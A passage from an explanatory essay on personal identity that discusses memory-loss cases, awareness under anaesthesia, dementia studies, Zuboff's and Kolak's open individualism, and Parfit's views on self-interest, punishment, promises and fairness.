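Klein, who first described the case with the philosopher Shaun Nichols, concludes that the mind adds the sense of having been there when it recalls a memory, rather than storing it as part of the memory. This would help Parfit, who had to invent Jane to illustrate quasi-memory. R.B.'s memories were real, but they seem to have left open whose experiences they were. He had to infer that he was the boy on the beach, much as you might infer from an old diary that you once had measles. If we believe him, those experiences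 had been his all along, just as the meditator's ten minutes were hers.

A single case is weak evidence, and Klein says he knows of no earlier report of this kind of memory loss. Two older cases are only partly similar. The published details of one are too brief to show how closely it matches R.B.'s. In the other, a man had lost his past and relearned it from other people, so it naturally seemed to him like a set of stories. Nearly everything we know about R.B.'s experience comes from his own descriptions, some of which he gave after he left hospital. He had taken strong painkillers there, but had stopped by the time of the tests.

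Klein also admits that R.B. could have been piecing scenes together from facts he knew about his life, though Klein thinks this is less likely. R.B.'s detachment affected only his memories from before the injury, which distinguishes it from depersonalisation.

If R.B.'s reports are reliable, a memory can lack the feeling of having been there. *The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling* divides the experience of remembering into three parts: a feeling that the event is past, a feeling that it was in *your* past, and a feeling that your present memory comes from your experience of it. The paper allows that one of these may be missing in unusual cases. Philosophers could then disagree about whether R.B. was really remembering, but the answer wouldn't change who had been on the beach.

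### "She isn't the same person any more"

Families of people with dementia sometimes say that the person they knew has gone. Nichols and the psychologist Nina Strohminger studied which changes lead people to say this. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes two of their studies. In an online survey, they gave participants imaginary cases, including a version of the brain transplant, and found that people treated moral traits as more central to who someone is than memory or other mental abilities.

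They then turned to the relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS mainly attacks the nerves that control movement, Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first, and frontotemporal dementia often changes how people treat others. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, describes patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia as less empathetic and less sensitive to guilt, and says they often see accidental harm as intentional.

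Strohminger and Nichols found that changes in a patient's moral character best predicted whether relatives thought the patient no longer seemed the same person. Memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. Frontotemporal dementia disturbed relatives' sense of who the patient was more than Alzheimer's disease or ALS did.

This study measures how much relatives think a patient's character has stayed the same, not whether the patient still exists. A man may say that his wife isn't the same person since she became ill, and still visit her in the nursing home. He is sad because this has happened to *her*. If he believed his wife had died and a stranger had taken her bed, he would have much less reason to be upset by the stranger's rudeness.

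Readers of Schwenkler and colleagues' story about Phineas seem to have drawn the same distinction. But *The moral self and moral duties*, which asked what moral duties people feel towards someone who has changed, argues that likeness can't be the only explanation for findings about moral change, and that people's answers partly reflect their views on identity. It concedes that its design couldn't fully separate likeness from identity. It also suggests that the importance of moral character may explain why people still regard Alzheimer's patients as the same person after severe memory loss.

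If so, most people don't share Locke's view that a person goes where their memories go, and they don't seem to think every kind of likeness counts equally. Relatives' judgments are some evidence of what we mean by "the same person", but a whole family could agree that Grandfather was gone and be wrong.

### Squeezing a hand and forgetting it

Amnesia can also last for a few minutes in a healthy brain. Before many operations, an anaesthetist gives the patient one drug to cause unconsciousness and another to relax the muscles, so she couldn't move even if she were awake. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the muscle relaxant, to keep that drug out of the forearm. The hand can still move, and the anaesthetist asks her to squeeze it.

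Some patients are conscious under general anaesthesia but don't remember it afterward. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues tested patients in several countries shortly after doctors had put a breathing tube into the windpipe, which is a strong and unpleasant stimulus. According to the University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, 4.6% of patients overall and 11% of those under 40 showed connected consciousness, meaning awareness of their surroundings. Only one or two patients in every thousand wake from an operation and remember having been aware.

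A larger study of young adults confirmed the higher figure. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that 37 of 338 people aged 18 to 40 (11%) responded to commands, and that none of them remembered the commands after surgery. Rates are higher when researchers look beyond the moment just after intubation. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point.

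It isn't certain that a patient who squeezes a hand is having an experience. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that these patients don't move on their own to signal that they are awake, though you would expect someone frightened or in pain to do so. But the responses aren't just twitches. In the study of young adults, the researchers also spoke nonsense to the patients, and thirteen people responded only to the command, while four responded only to the nonsense.

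Being aware and remembering nothing also has a good explanation. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes experiments on mice that lacked a particular brain receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them as much as it did ordinary mice but didn't impair their memory. So an anaesthetic can block memory formation and cause sedation by different routes, and a dose might block memory formation without causing full sedation.

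Suppose a woman feels the tube in her throat, squeezes the anaesthetist's hand when he asks her to, and an hour later remembers none of it. Locke's view seems to imply that the discomfort wasn't hers, which would be a very odd thing to tell her. If she learned the next day what had happened, she might well be angry on her own behalf, and would be entitled to ask for more anaesthetic next time.

She could lose the memory and still have had the experience because the same living woman, with the same brain, was on the table and in the recovery room. H.M., K.C. and R.B. also each remained the same living person with the same brain, but you and the girl with the burnt hand have different bodies and brains. These cases weaken only one reason for denying that the girl's pain will be yours, which is that she won't remember you.

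## Could all conscious lives have the same experiencer?

Open individualists think the girl's pain will still be yours, because they believe all conscious lives have the same experiencer. Versions of the idea are more than two thousand years old. In the *Chāndogya Upanishad*, an Indian text, a father teaches his son about the source of everything that exists, and repeatedly tells him, "You are that." Advaita Vedānta, the school of Hindu philosophy whose most famous teacher was Śaṅkara, took such passages to mean that the self in each of us is a single awareness, which only seems to be many.

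Gauḍapāda, an earlier Advaita teacher, compared this awareness to space. The space inside a jar seems separate from the space around it, but making the jar doesn't divide space, so nothing has to rejoin when the jar breaks. He also used the comparison to explain why people don't share pleasures and pains, just as smoke in one jar doesn't dirty the space in the others. The comparison clarifies the view but is weak evidence for it, because the spaces in two jars are still different regions. Sāṃkhya, a rival Hindu school, held that there are many selves, partly because people are born and die separately.

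The physicist Erwin Schrödinger drew on the Upanishads in the epilogue to *What Is Life?* (1944). He pointed out that nobody ever experiences more than one consciousness, and concluded that there is only one, which we see under different aspects. He compared this to the discovery that Gaurisankar and Mount Everest were the same peak seen from different valleys, though a surveyor had established in 1903 that they are two mountains. Schrödinger's observation doesn't show that there is only one consciousness, because each of us would experience only one however many there were.

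Daniel Kolak and Arnold Zuboff have since argued for the view in detail. Zuboff began thinking about it as a schoolboy in Connecticut in 1961, and published his main paper in 1990 and a book, *Finding Myself*, in 2025. People Who Read People's *Is your existence improbable?* (2026), an interview with Zuboff, quotes Thomas Nagel's foreword to the book. Nagel expects many readers to find the conclusion outrageous but thinks it deserves a hearing. Zuboff told the interviewer he was "100% certain" of it. He made the case again a few months later in Closer To Truth's *Arnold Zuboff on Why You Are Every Conscious Being* (2026).

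### Borders that do not separate anyone

Kolak distinguishes borders from boundaries, a distinction Edralis explains in *Awareness Monism (9/11)*, part of a master's thesis that defends a similar view. A border is anything that might separate two people, such as being made of different matter, having different memories or being in different places. A boundary is a border that really does separate them. Kolak thinks there are many borders between you and the girl but no boundaries. He mainly tries to show that there is no good reason to reject open individualism, rather than to prove it.

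Kolak points out that the same borders exist within a single life. You are made of different matter from the child you once were, and you have a different character. You can be in Oslo on Monday and in Lima on Tuesday. If these differences don't make you two people over time, he sees no reason why they should make two people at one time. He says that if you identify yourself with the person who existed a moment ago, you already believe in reincarnation, because that moment of your life is over.

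Kolak's treatment of memory resembles Williams's story about the torturer. Kolak imagines a virus, "Memoraids", that gradually replaces your memories and character with new ones while causing you intense pain. He says he would fear the pain, not death. Like Williams's victim, though, the patient has one living body throughout.

Kolak also reverses Parfit's argument about fission. He agrees that you would lose nothing that matters if your brain were divided between Lefty and Righty, but he thinks identity is what matters, so both of them must be you. In *Room for a view*, Kolak (2008) says that nearly all philosophers writing on the subject have wrongly assumed that fission destroys identity. Parfit thinks memory can make us believe in a lasting person who isn't there, while Kolak thinks it makes us believe we are separate, since each of us remembers only one life.

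Edralis doubts that Parfit and Kolak really disagree. Parfit uses "person" to mean a human being with particular memories and character traits, while Kolak uses it to mean a subject with no features of its own, like a blank screen on which any film can appear. This seems right about much of their dispute, but it leaves open whether such a subject exists and, if so, why there should be only one.

Catterson (2008), in *Changing the subject*, argues that even if we can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for telling one person from another, it doesn't follow that there is only one person. There can be twenty ships in a harbour even if we can't say exactly which repairs a ship could survive. Kolak's arguments show that many of the usual reasons for thinking that you can't be the girl are weaker than they look, but they don't show that you are her.

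### Two brains on an operating table

In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff describes the thought experiment that first led him to his view. A mad scientist has just taken your brain out of your head and put it on an operating table beside an exact duplicate. Electrodes give both brains the signals yours would be getting if it were still in your head, so it seems to you that you are still reading this page. Most people would say that there are two experiencers with two exactly similar experiences, like two ashtrays of the same design.

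The scientist instantly exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other brain. You don't seem to have moved to the other end of the table, and it is hard to make sense of a quarter of you having moved, so you are presumably still where you were. The same seems true when he exchanges the second, third and fourth quarters. By then all the matter of your original brain is at the other end of the table, but you are still at your end.

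But if the scientist had picked up the two brains and swapped their places, we would say that you had moved. The results of the two procedures are exactly alike except in their history. Zuboff finds it very hard to believe that a difference in history could decide where you are. He concludes that only one experience and one experiencer were present in both brains all along.

Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* on a shelf are two objects but one novel, with one Huck. If you cut both copies in half down the spine and swap their first halves, you change the copies but not the novel. Philosophers call the novel a type and the copies its tokens. Zuboff thinks we wrongly count experiences as tokens. If a meteorite destroyed you in the middle of this sentence, and a brain in exactly the same state finished reading it in a distant galaxy a billion years later,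 he thinks *you* would have finished reading it.

One could reply that history does matter. Only history distinguishes an original painting from a perfect forgery. The two procedures also differ in what happens to the brain activity, which could plausibly matter to an experiencer. When the scientist exchanges quarters, each brain's activity continues in the same place in new material, as a whirlpool stays behind a rock while the water flows through it. When he picks up the brains, the activity moves with them. Someone who thinks that an experiencer depends on continuous brain activity can therefore say that you stay put in the first case and move in the second. Parfit could say instead that whether you have moved is an empty question.

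Counting experiences as types also has a strange result. If both brains were in exactly the same agony, there would be only one pain, and anaesthetising one brain would not reduce the amount of pain.

### What makes an experience mine?

Even if Zuboff is right about duplicates, that doesn't settle the case of the girl, who isn't your duplicate. To extend his argument to her, he lets the two brains diverge, so that one registers a jab in the back while the other registers a friendly voice. If you were in both brains a moment ago, Zuboff thinks nothing could make your next experience one rather than the other, so you experience both, though never together. On his view, then, having different experiences doesn't make two experiencers.

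Zuboff thinks an experience is yours because of its immediacy, meaning that it is present in the first person to whoever has it. In a later essay, he asks how much your present experience could change and still be yours. You could be seeing different colours or having a wild dream. You could have eaten different food for years, so that your body consisted of different atoms. He thinks these details are no more essential to you than your clothes. All that remains to make a pain yours is that it hurts you in a way other people's pain doesn't. But every pain hurts like that for whoever has it, so he concludes that every pain is yours.

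On his account, we don't notice this because immediacy always comes with one body and one set of memories. He imagines people who have only ever seen one red object, and who might think that nothing could be red without having that object's shape.

But if these people came across a second red object, they would learn that two things can have the same colour, not that there is only one thing. Zahavi's for-me-ness raised the same problem. The fact that your own experience could have been very different also doesn't show that every experience is yours. Your neighbour's house would still be hers if she painted it blue and replaced its bricks one by one. Every homeowner in the street can correctly call their own house "mine", but they are still different people.

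Zuboff has another argument that might help. If you had been born with one different gene, or had one different memory, you would surely still have existed, and you wouldn't have been even slightly less present in the world. By adding small differences like these one at a time, we could reach the body and mind of any conscious being, and Zuboff thinks you would have been fully present at every step.

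Zuboff compares this to Newton's thought experiment about a cannonball, not to the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which each grain matters a little. If you fire a cannonball from a high mountain faster and faster, it eventually circles the earth as the moon does. The added speed doesn't change the kind of matter it is made of, so there was no need to think the moon was made of a special heavenly matter. Zuboff thinks genes and memories are just as irrelevant to who is having an experience.

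Parfit used a similar series, ending with a replica of Greta Garbo, to argue that in some cases there is no answer to whether the person would be you. Zuboff rules this out because he thinks your presence in an experience is all or nothing, which Parfit denies. A defender of the simple view could accept every step and still reject the conclusion. She could say that you might have had the girl's body but somebody else will in fact have it, since being able to have either body doesn't imply having both.

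### Why don't you feel the girl's pain?

If all experiences are yours, it seems strange that you feel only a few of them. Zuboff answers with a version of Parfit's physics exam thought experiment. Suppose you can press a button that anaesthetises your corpus callosum for an evening. The radio will broadcast a concert you have longed to hear, but you also have to study some dull recordings. You send the music to your right hemisphere and the recordings to your left, and press the button.

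If a stroke had destroyed your left hemisphere, you would have enjoyed the concert, and if it had destroyed your right, you would have had to sit through the recordings. Zuboff thinks that neither experience could stop being yours just because the other hemisphere was also active. You would therefore have both, and each would seem to be the only thing you were experiencing. When the anaesthetic wore off, you would remember both. He thinks these memories would reveal that both experiences had been yours, not make them yours afterwards.

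On his view, you don't feel the girl's burn for the same reason you don't hear the concert while you are studying, which is that no working nerves connect the two. He claims nothing about telepathy or a shared mind. Much of your own experience is also out of reach, such as the fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago, which you tasted but can't recall.

Zuboff also describes patients with damage that cuts off the visual part of the brain from the part that controls speech. Such a patient may say that he is blind and yet use his eyes to move around and pick things up, so he seems both to see and not to see. We may be tempted to say that there are two experiencers in a split-brain patient, but Zuboff thinks nobody is tempted to say this here, because the patient's speech is still connected to the movements that vision guides.

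These examples are a good answer to the objection, because they suggest that one experiencer can have experiences that are cut off from each other. (The concert argument assumes that both hemispheres would be conscious, which some people doubt.) But the examples give little positive support to universalism, since both halves of the evening could instead be yours because they would happen to one animal with one brain.

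The memories don't settle the question either. Parfit's Jane has one of Paul's memories of Venice, but we don't have to say that she was there.

### A thousand coins

Zuboff thinks probability settles the question. Suppose you walk into a room and see a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up. One person tells you your host dropped a box of fair coins, and another tells you the coins all had two heads. The result was certain if the coins were double-headed, but if they were fair, its chance was 1 in 2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 302 digits.

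To update your opinion, you multiply the odds you would have given beforehand by the ratio of these two probabilities. Even if you had thought fair coins were a trillion times more likely, you should now be almost completely certain that the coins had two heads.

Zuboff applies the same reasoning to your birth. He estimates that about 200 million sperm were competing to fertilise the egg. On the ordinary view, if any other sperm had succeeded, your parents would have had a different child and you would never have existed. Your parents also had to be conceived, each against the same odds, so the chance of all three conceptions is 1 in 200 million cubed, or 1 in 8 followed by 24 zeros. If you include your four grandparents, it is about 1 in 10 to the power of 58. With 37 conceptions, which takes you back to your great-great-great-grandparents, your existence becomes less likely than the thousand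 heads.

If universalism is true, any conscious being would have been you, so you were certain to exist as long as there was any consciousness at all, whichever sperm fertilised the egg. Zuboff therefore thinks that your existence is even stronger evidence for universalism than the heads are evidence that the coins are double-headed.

You might object that improbable things happen all the time. Any order in which you deal a pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but that doesn't show that someone rigged the deal. Zuboff answers that an improbable result is a coincidence only if something independent of the result had already picked it out. A roulette ball always lands on some number, but it is surprising if it lands on the only number anyone bet on.

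The same event can also be a coincidence for one person and not for another. If someone introduces you to a lottery winner *because* he won, you have no reason to be amazed, but he does. So Zuboff doesn't think you should be surprised that other people exist. He thinks only your own existence is evidence for universalism, and only for you.

### Waking up in the hotel

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who presents Closer To Truth, raises what he calls the obvious objection. Only people who exist can wonder why they exist, so we shouldn't be surprised that everyone who asks the question exists. Kuhn accepts the objection but admits he isn't comfortable with it.

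In reply, Zuboff describes a hotel with countless rooms and a drugged sleeper in each. The organisers play one of two games. In the hard game, they toss a coin a thousand times in each room and wake the sleeper only if every toss matches a list of heads and tails given to that sleeper beforehand. In the easy game, they wake everybody. You wake up and learn the rules. Only people who have woken up can ask which game it was, but you should still be almost certain that it was the easy one.

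If the organisers played the hard game, a few people would wake up and wrongly conclude that it was the easy game. Zuboff says you needn't worry that you are one of them, because in that game you would almost certainly still be asleep.

He adds a visitor whom the organisers will take to see someone who has woken up, whichever game they play, so the visitor learns nothing about the game from seeing that person awake. The visitor can agree that the person is reasoning correctly, but he can't draw the same conclusion himself.

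The story does answer Kuhn's objection. You had to be awake to notice anything, but that doesn't make it likely that you would wake up in the hard game. But the hotel differs from your birth because the sleepers existed before the organisers tossed any coins, so each of them could have been unlucky. Before your conception, nobody was waiting to find out which sperm would win. Zuboff says that you have to be yourself, "win or lose", but if another sperm had won, you would never have existed. If "you" refers to whoever grew from that egg and sperm, nothing had picked you out independently of the result, so by Zuboff's own test there was no coincidence.

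We can change the hotel to make it more like birth. Suppose the rooms are empty at first, and the organisers use a thousand coin tosses as a recipe for making a person. In one game they make one person from a random recipe, and in the other they make a person from every possible recipe. You come into existence and learn the rules. Should you think they probably made every possible person?

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Some think that your existence is evidence for whichever theory implies more people. But as Nick Bostrom has pointed out, this reasoning could make one theory of the universe a trillion times likelier than another merely because it implied a trillion times as many people. Others think you have learned only that somebody exists, which was certain in both games. Zuboff's argument works only if you have learned more than that.

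He could borrow Nida-Rümelin's claim that we understand the difference between your existing and your parents' having a child just like you instead. If that difference is real, your being here seems to be luck. The argument from probability is therefore strongest against people who already believe there is a further fact about who you are. Parfit could reply that there was never a particular person whose luck needed explaining.

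The reasoning in the hotel case would fail if universalism were true. Whoever woke up would be you, so you would be certain to wake up in either game, and waking up would give you no evidence about which game was played. Zuboff accepts this. He is using the ordinary view's assumptions to argue against it, which is fair.

### Are there other explanations?

Even if your existence does need explaining, universalism is not the only view that would make it unsurprising, though Zuboff calls it "the only game in town". For example, there might be a fixed number of souls that have always existed, each always reborn after it dies. It would then be no accident that you are alive at some time, and there would still be many experiencers.

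Zuboff considers the view that God picks which people exist, and answers that God's picking you is no likelier than the sperm you came from fertilizing the egg. That answer doesn't apply here, because nobody picks the souls. He could ask why your soul is among those that exist, but universalists face a similar question about why the only experiencer is you. He said on the podcast People Who Read People that he isn't interested in simply saying there is one person, since that could make your existence even less likely than the ordinary view does. He claims instead that an experience needs only immediacy to be yours. If we accept that, the odds don't matter, because we have already accepted universalism.

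Zuboff's own claim about duplicates suggests another explanation of why you exist. Suppose that any exact duplicate of you would be you, and that the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere. You would then be certain to exist, and the girl could still be someone else. Zuboff objects that you were lucky to be a physically possible kind of person, since you might have been someone who could exist only with memories of years spent flying on winged horses. But this again assumes that you were already there before it was settled what kind of person you had to be.

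He thinks Buddhism makes the odds of your existing even worse. If a self lasts only for a moment, and the slightest change in the experience would make it a different self, then it was extraordinarily unlikely that you would exist at this moment. That could be a problem for Strawson, who thinks there are many short-lived subjects. It isn't a problem for someone who denies that there are any experiencers, because on that view nobody could have missed out on existing.

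Zuboff makes a similar argument about physics. Some basic numbers in the laws of nature seem to lie within the narrow range that allows life. Many physicists suggest there are countless universes with different laws, and that we naturally find ourselves in one where life is possible. When Zuboff argued for many universes in 1974, the logician Robert Stalnaker objected that if you survive a long game of Russian roulette, you can't infer that many other games took place, because other people's games don't improve your chances.

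In 1981 Zuboff concluded that Stalnaker was right, unless you would have existed in whichever universe allowed life. Zuboff now claims that the existence of many universes can explain the laws of physics only if universalism is true. But a physicist may only want to explain why there are observers at all. This returns us to the earlier dispute about whether anyone also has to explain why *you* are one of them.

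### One experiencer or none?

The hardest objection to universalism is that it may not differ from the view that there is no experiencer. Nagel imagined a complete description of the world that didn't use words like "I", "here" or "now". It would mention Thomas Nagel and everything he thought and felt, but it would seem to leave out the fact that *he* was Thomas Nagel.

Zuboff answers that everyone in the description thinks that only they are really "me", and that this is an illusion in every case, so the description leaves nothing out. Parfit could agree. Both think that beyond the experiences and the connections between them, no further fact makes some experiences yours and not anyone else's. Parfit concludes that experiences have no separately existing owner, while Zuboff concludes that they all have the same one.

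It is hard to see what people who think all conscious lives have the same experiencer disagree about with people who don't. We normally use "mine" to tell some experiences from others, and it can't do that if every experience is mine. Zuboff compares "me" with "now". He thinks every time is now for the people living in it, and that no time is the only real now, but he doesn't conclude that there is only one time. By the same reasoning, we could say that there are many experiencers, each of whom is "me" from the inside.

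He even says it doesn't matter whether we express his view as "all persons are I" or as "you and I are the same person". If the wording doesn't matter, it is unclear why we should insist that there is only one experiencer.

Thomson (2008), in *Counting subjects*, makes a related objection to Kolak. He argues that Kolak's reasoning shows that the subject can't be counted, not that there is exactly one. He compares the subject to what Kant called the transcendental unity of apperception, which is a formal feature of experience rather than a thing. It is, roughly, the fact that you can attach "I think" to any of your thoughts.

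A defender can say that a claim may be true of everything and still be informative, as was the discovery that all known living things share an ancestor. But biologists could have found otherwise, and we know what sort of evidence would have shown it. By contrast, nothing in anyone's experience would differ whether there were one experiencer, eight billion, or none.

Zuboff could also say that "mine" still marks a real contrast between things that someone feels and things that nobody feels. A stone has no experiences that could be anyone's. He insists that he is extending the real "I" to every conscious being, not denying that it exists. But someone who thinks there are no experiencers can also say that burns hurt and stones feel nothing.

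Perhaps the two views differ in what you should expect. If there is one experiencer, it seems that you will feel the girl's burn, whereas if there is none, it seems that nobody now reading this will feel even tomorrow's toothache. Someone who switched views would feel that she had changed her mind about her future, as Nida-Rümelin's Tim did when he changed his theory of identity. But Tim's feeling is evidence of a real difference only if there is a further fact about whose future it is. Zuboff can't appeal to such a fact, because he thinks that the complete description leaves nothing out.

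A different kind of universalist could hold that the experiencer is a real thing, such as the single awareness of Advaita or Nagel's world soul. There would then be a clear difference between one experiencer and none. But we would need reasons to believe that this thing exists and that there is only one of it, and experience can't provide either. A single soul divided among many bodies could feel exactly like many souls, just as Kant's series of souls could feel exactly like one.

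Zuboff rejects this version. He says his view no more posits a strange new substance than saying that many different books are all writing posits a strange new book. That makes his universalism easier to believe but hard to distinguish from Parfit's view. If he is right, to say that you will live the girl's life is to say that her burn will hurt her as yours hurt you, and that this is all it is for a pain to be yours.

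## What follows for the fear of death, self-interest and concern for others?

Parfit found his view of personal identity consoling. While he believed that his existence was a further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel that he moved through faster each year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls vanished. Other people seemed closer, he worried less about his own future, and death seemed less bad.

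Part of this comfort came from describing death differently. Instead of telling himself that he will be dead, he thinks that no later experience will be directly linked to his present ones by memories or intentions. Other links will remain, because people will remember him and may act on his advice. He treats a coming ordeal in the same way, and finds it less frightening to think of it as suffering that will be related in certain ways to his present experiences.

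Someone else could accept this description and feel worse. If living until tomorrow never involves the further fact you were hoping for, going to sleep may start to seem like dying. Parfit agrees that, by the standards of his old view, ordinary survival is about as bad as teletransportation. He says he is reporting only how his new view affected him. When Hume thought hard about his own sceptical arguments, he became so gloomy that he needed dinner and backgammon to recover.

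### Do you have a reason to care about your own future?

Parfit's feelings don't show whether anyone has a *reason* to care about their own future. On what he calls the Extreme Claim, reductionism implies that nobody has a reason for special concern about their own future. You would have some reason to prevent the pain you will feel next week, but no more than you have to prevent a stranger's. On the Moderate Claim, Relation R gives you a reason for special concern even though there is no further fact.

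Butler thought that Locke's view led to something like the Extreme Claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Reid argued that Locke had to be wrong because his account would force absurd changes in how we plan and whom we hold responsible. But a disturbing claim can still be true. John Perry, a reductionist, comes close to accepting the Extreme Claim. He thinks the fact that a future pain will be yours gives you no extra reason to prevent it, unless the pain would interfere with something you are trying to do.

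Fission shows how someone might arrive at this view. Suppose you have a soul and it goes with Righty. Lefty's headaches won't be yours, so you could reasonably say you have no special reason to worry about them, although he has your memories and character. Now suppose you stop believing in souls. Your relation to yourself tomorrow is then of the same kind as your relation to Lefty. If shared memories and character gave you no special reason to worry about Lefty's headaches, it is hard to see why they should give you one to worry about your own tomorrow.

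A defender of the Moderate Claim can answer that parents have reasons to care about their children without any further fact that makes them the same person. Parfit thinks this answer is weaker than it seems. You may be more distressed to learn that your daughter will be in pain than that you will, but you don't *anticipate* her pain, and perhaps only a further fact could justify anticipation. He once compared the further fact to the sun and psychological continuity to the moon, which looks faint by day but dominates the sky at night. He later accepted that an opponent could reply that night is not day.

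He finds no argument that refutes either claim. He also warns against relying on the fact that everyone cares about their own future. Animals without this concern would have been less likely to survive and pass on their genes, so we would all have it whether or not we had a reason for it.

### Smoking, crime and a young Russian's promise

Far fewer psychological links connect you with yourself in forty years than with yourself tomorrow. Parfit concludes that, if the Moderate Claim is right, you may care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, because there are fewer links and not because the pain is further away. This conflicts with the familiar theory that a rational person cares equally about every part of her future.

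Parfit agrees that every part of your future is equally yours, but doesn't think you must therefore care about every part equally. He compares this to saying that all your relatives are equally your relatives. The birds outside your window are your very distant cousins, but they have no claim to the same share of your estate as your children. As Anomaly (2008) points out in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Parfit's view permits you to care less about your old age if your links to it are weaker, but doesn't require you to.

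A boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may die painfully in fifty years, may therefore not be irrational. Parfit still thinks he is acting wrongly, because it is wrong to impose the risk of a painful early death on anyone, including his older self. The boy treats that self much as people treat future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves. This also makes it easier to justify stopping him, since most of us think we may prevent serious wrongdoing more readily than foolishness.

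Parfit takes a similar view of punishment in his 1973 essay *Later selves and moral principles*. He suggests treating a convict who has changed greatly since his crime like a sane accomplice of the man who committed it. The weaker the convict's links to the criminal, the less punishment he would deserve, just as an accomplice deserves less the less he was involved. This might partly explain why the law sets time limits on some prosecutions. In a later example, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Unlike Locke, Parfit doesn't think that forgetting a crime is enough to excuse it, and he gives more weight to changes of character.

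The Extreme Claim about punishment is that nobody ever deserves it, because only a further fact could make you responsible for a past crime. Parfit again supports this with the case of Lefty, who on the soul view is not you and so doesn't deserve punishment for what you did. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, objects that in ordinary cases the convict *is* the criminal, whatever identity consists in, and that deciding continuity is enough for identity includes deciding it is enough for responsibility. This is a good reply about punishment, because holding people responsible is a social practice. It works less well for pain, since changing a practice wouldn't settle whether you should dread your next operation.

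A promise involves the identity of two people, the person who makes it and the person who receives it. In Parfit's example, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit great estates in a few years and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the cynical man in front of her cannot release her from it.

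It is easy to sympathise with the wife, but the same reasoning could work against her. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. If her husband is now a different self for the purposes of promising, his marriage vows may no longer bind him.

### Can one person's happiness make up for another's pain?

Utilitarians think we should produce as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whoever has it. John Rawls objected that they ignore the distinction between persons. It makes sense to have a tooth out today to avoid worse pain later, because you are the one who benefits. But it would be unfair to pull out a stranger's tooth to spare you a slightly worse toothache.

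Parfit imagines imposing a hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit as an adult or for the similar benefit of a younger brother. Most people think it matters which. On a reductionist view, the tie between the child and the adult is less deep than we supposed, and this could change our view in opposite ways. We might decide that burdening the child for the adult's sake is also unfair, and so apply fairness within a life as well as between lives. Or we might decide that it matters less in general who gets a benefit, as utilitarians think. Parfit thinks reductionism gives some support to both changes, and that together they could lead to a utilitarian view, though they don't have to.

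Parfit separates compensating someone from outweighing what happens to them. The happiness of a million people can't compensate a man for being tortured, since he gets none of it, but a utilitarian can still say it outweighs his torture. A more extreme argument is that compensation requires the further fact, so a later benefit can't make up for an earlier burden even in your own life. A benefit could only make up for a burden felt at the same moment, as when the view from a mountain makes up for the freezing wind on your face. Fairness would then be about people's worst moments rather than who has the worst life. Parfit thinks we can reasonably accept or reject this conclusion.

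Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts that identity isn't what matters but denies that anything follows for morality. In his view, Relation R is mainly a matter of psychological continuity, which either holds or doesn't, rather than connectedness, which fades. Suppose you learn that you will develop Alzheimer's disease and that somebody will then torture you. The prospect of torture seems just as horrifying as it would if you were going to stay well. You would hate to lose your memories, but that doesn't mean you would care less about your future self without them, just as parents want their children to succeed but don't love them less if they fail. If continuity is what matters, the natural unit of concern is still a whole life.

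Steuwer also considers a young woman from a working-class family who expects university to change her deeply. It would be odd for her to give its benefits less weight because a rather different woman will enjoy them. Parfit could reply that he claimed only that doing so wouldn't be irrational, not that she had to do it.

Other people don't become closer on this view either. Steuwer argues that strong psychological links must include some "from the inside", such as remembering an experience from the point of view of the person who had it. Your friends may share your opinions, but outside science fiction nobody else remembers your childhood that way. Like Johnston, he denies that persons matter less because their existence consists in other things. Few people would say the *Mona Lisa* matters less because it consists of pigments on a poplar panel.

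### A life as a project

Susan Wolf says that Parfit convinced her of reductionism but that her interest in persons hasn't lessened at all. She asks why, if psychological links were what mattered, loving parents would make a small child less happy for the sake of the adult the child will become, since the two share so few of those links. Adams answers that parents treat the child's whole life as a project, which the child later takes over. Having that project allows people to marry, apply for a thirty-year mortgage or start research that will take twenty years. He doesn't think this concern for a whole life has to rest on a theory of identity, any more than love does.

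Christine Korsgaard gives a more ambitious, Kantian reply. She concedes that no deep fact makes you identical to whoever will have your body in the future, but argues that you must still regard yourself as the same *agent*. Friendships and careers take time, so in pursuing them you construct an identity that extends into the future. Anomaly quotes her conclusion that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead". He objects that a friendship may last only a few months and a rewarding project only a few weeks. Her argument gives you a reason to identify with your future self for that long, but not necessarily for a lifetime.

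Korsgaard's reply also explains some kinds of concern better than others. If you are writing a book, you have to think of the person who will finish it as you, or at least as somebody acting for you. But your reason to dread a pain next week doesn't seem to come from anything you are planning to do.

### Whose pain should you prevent?

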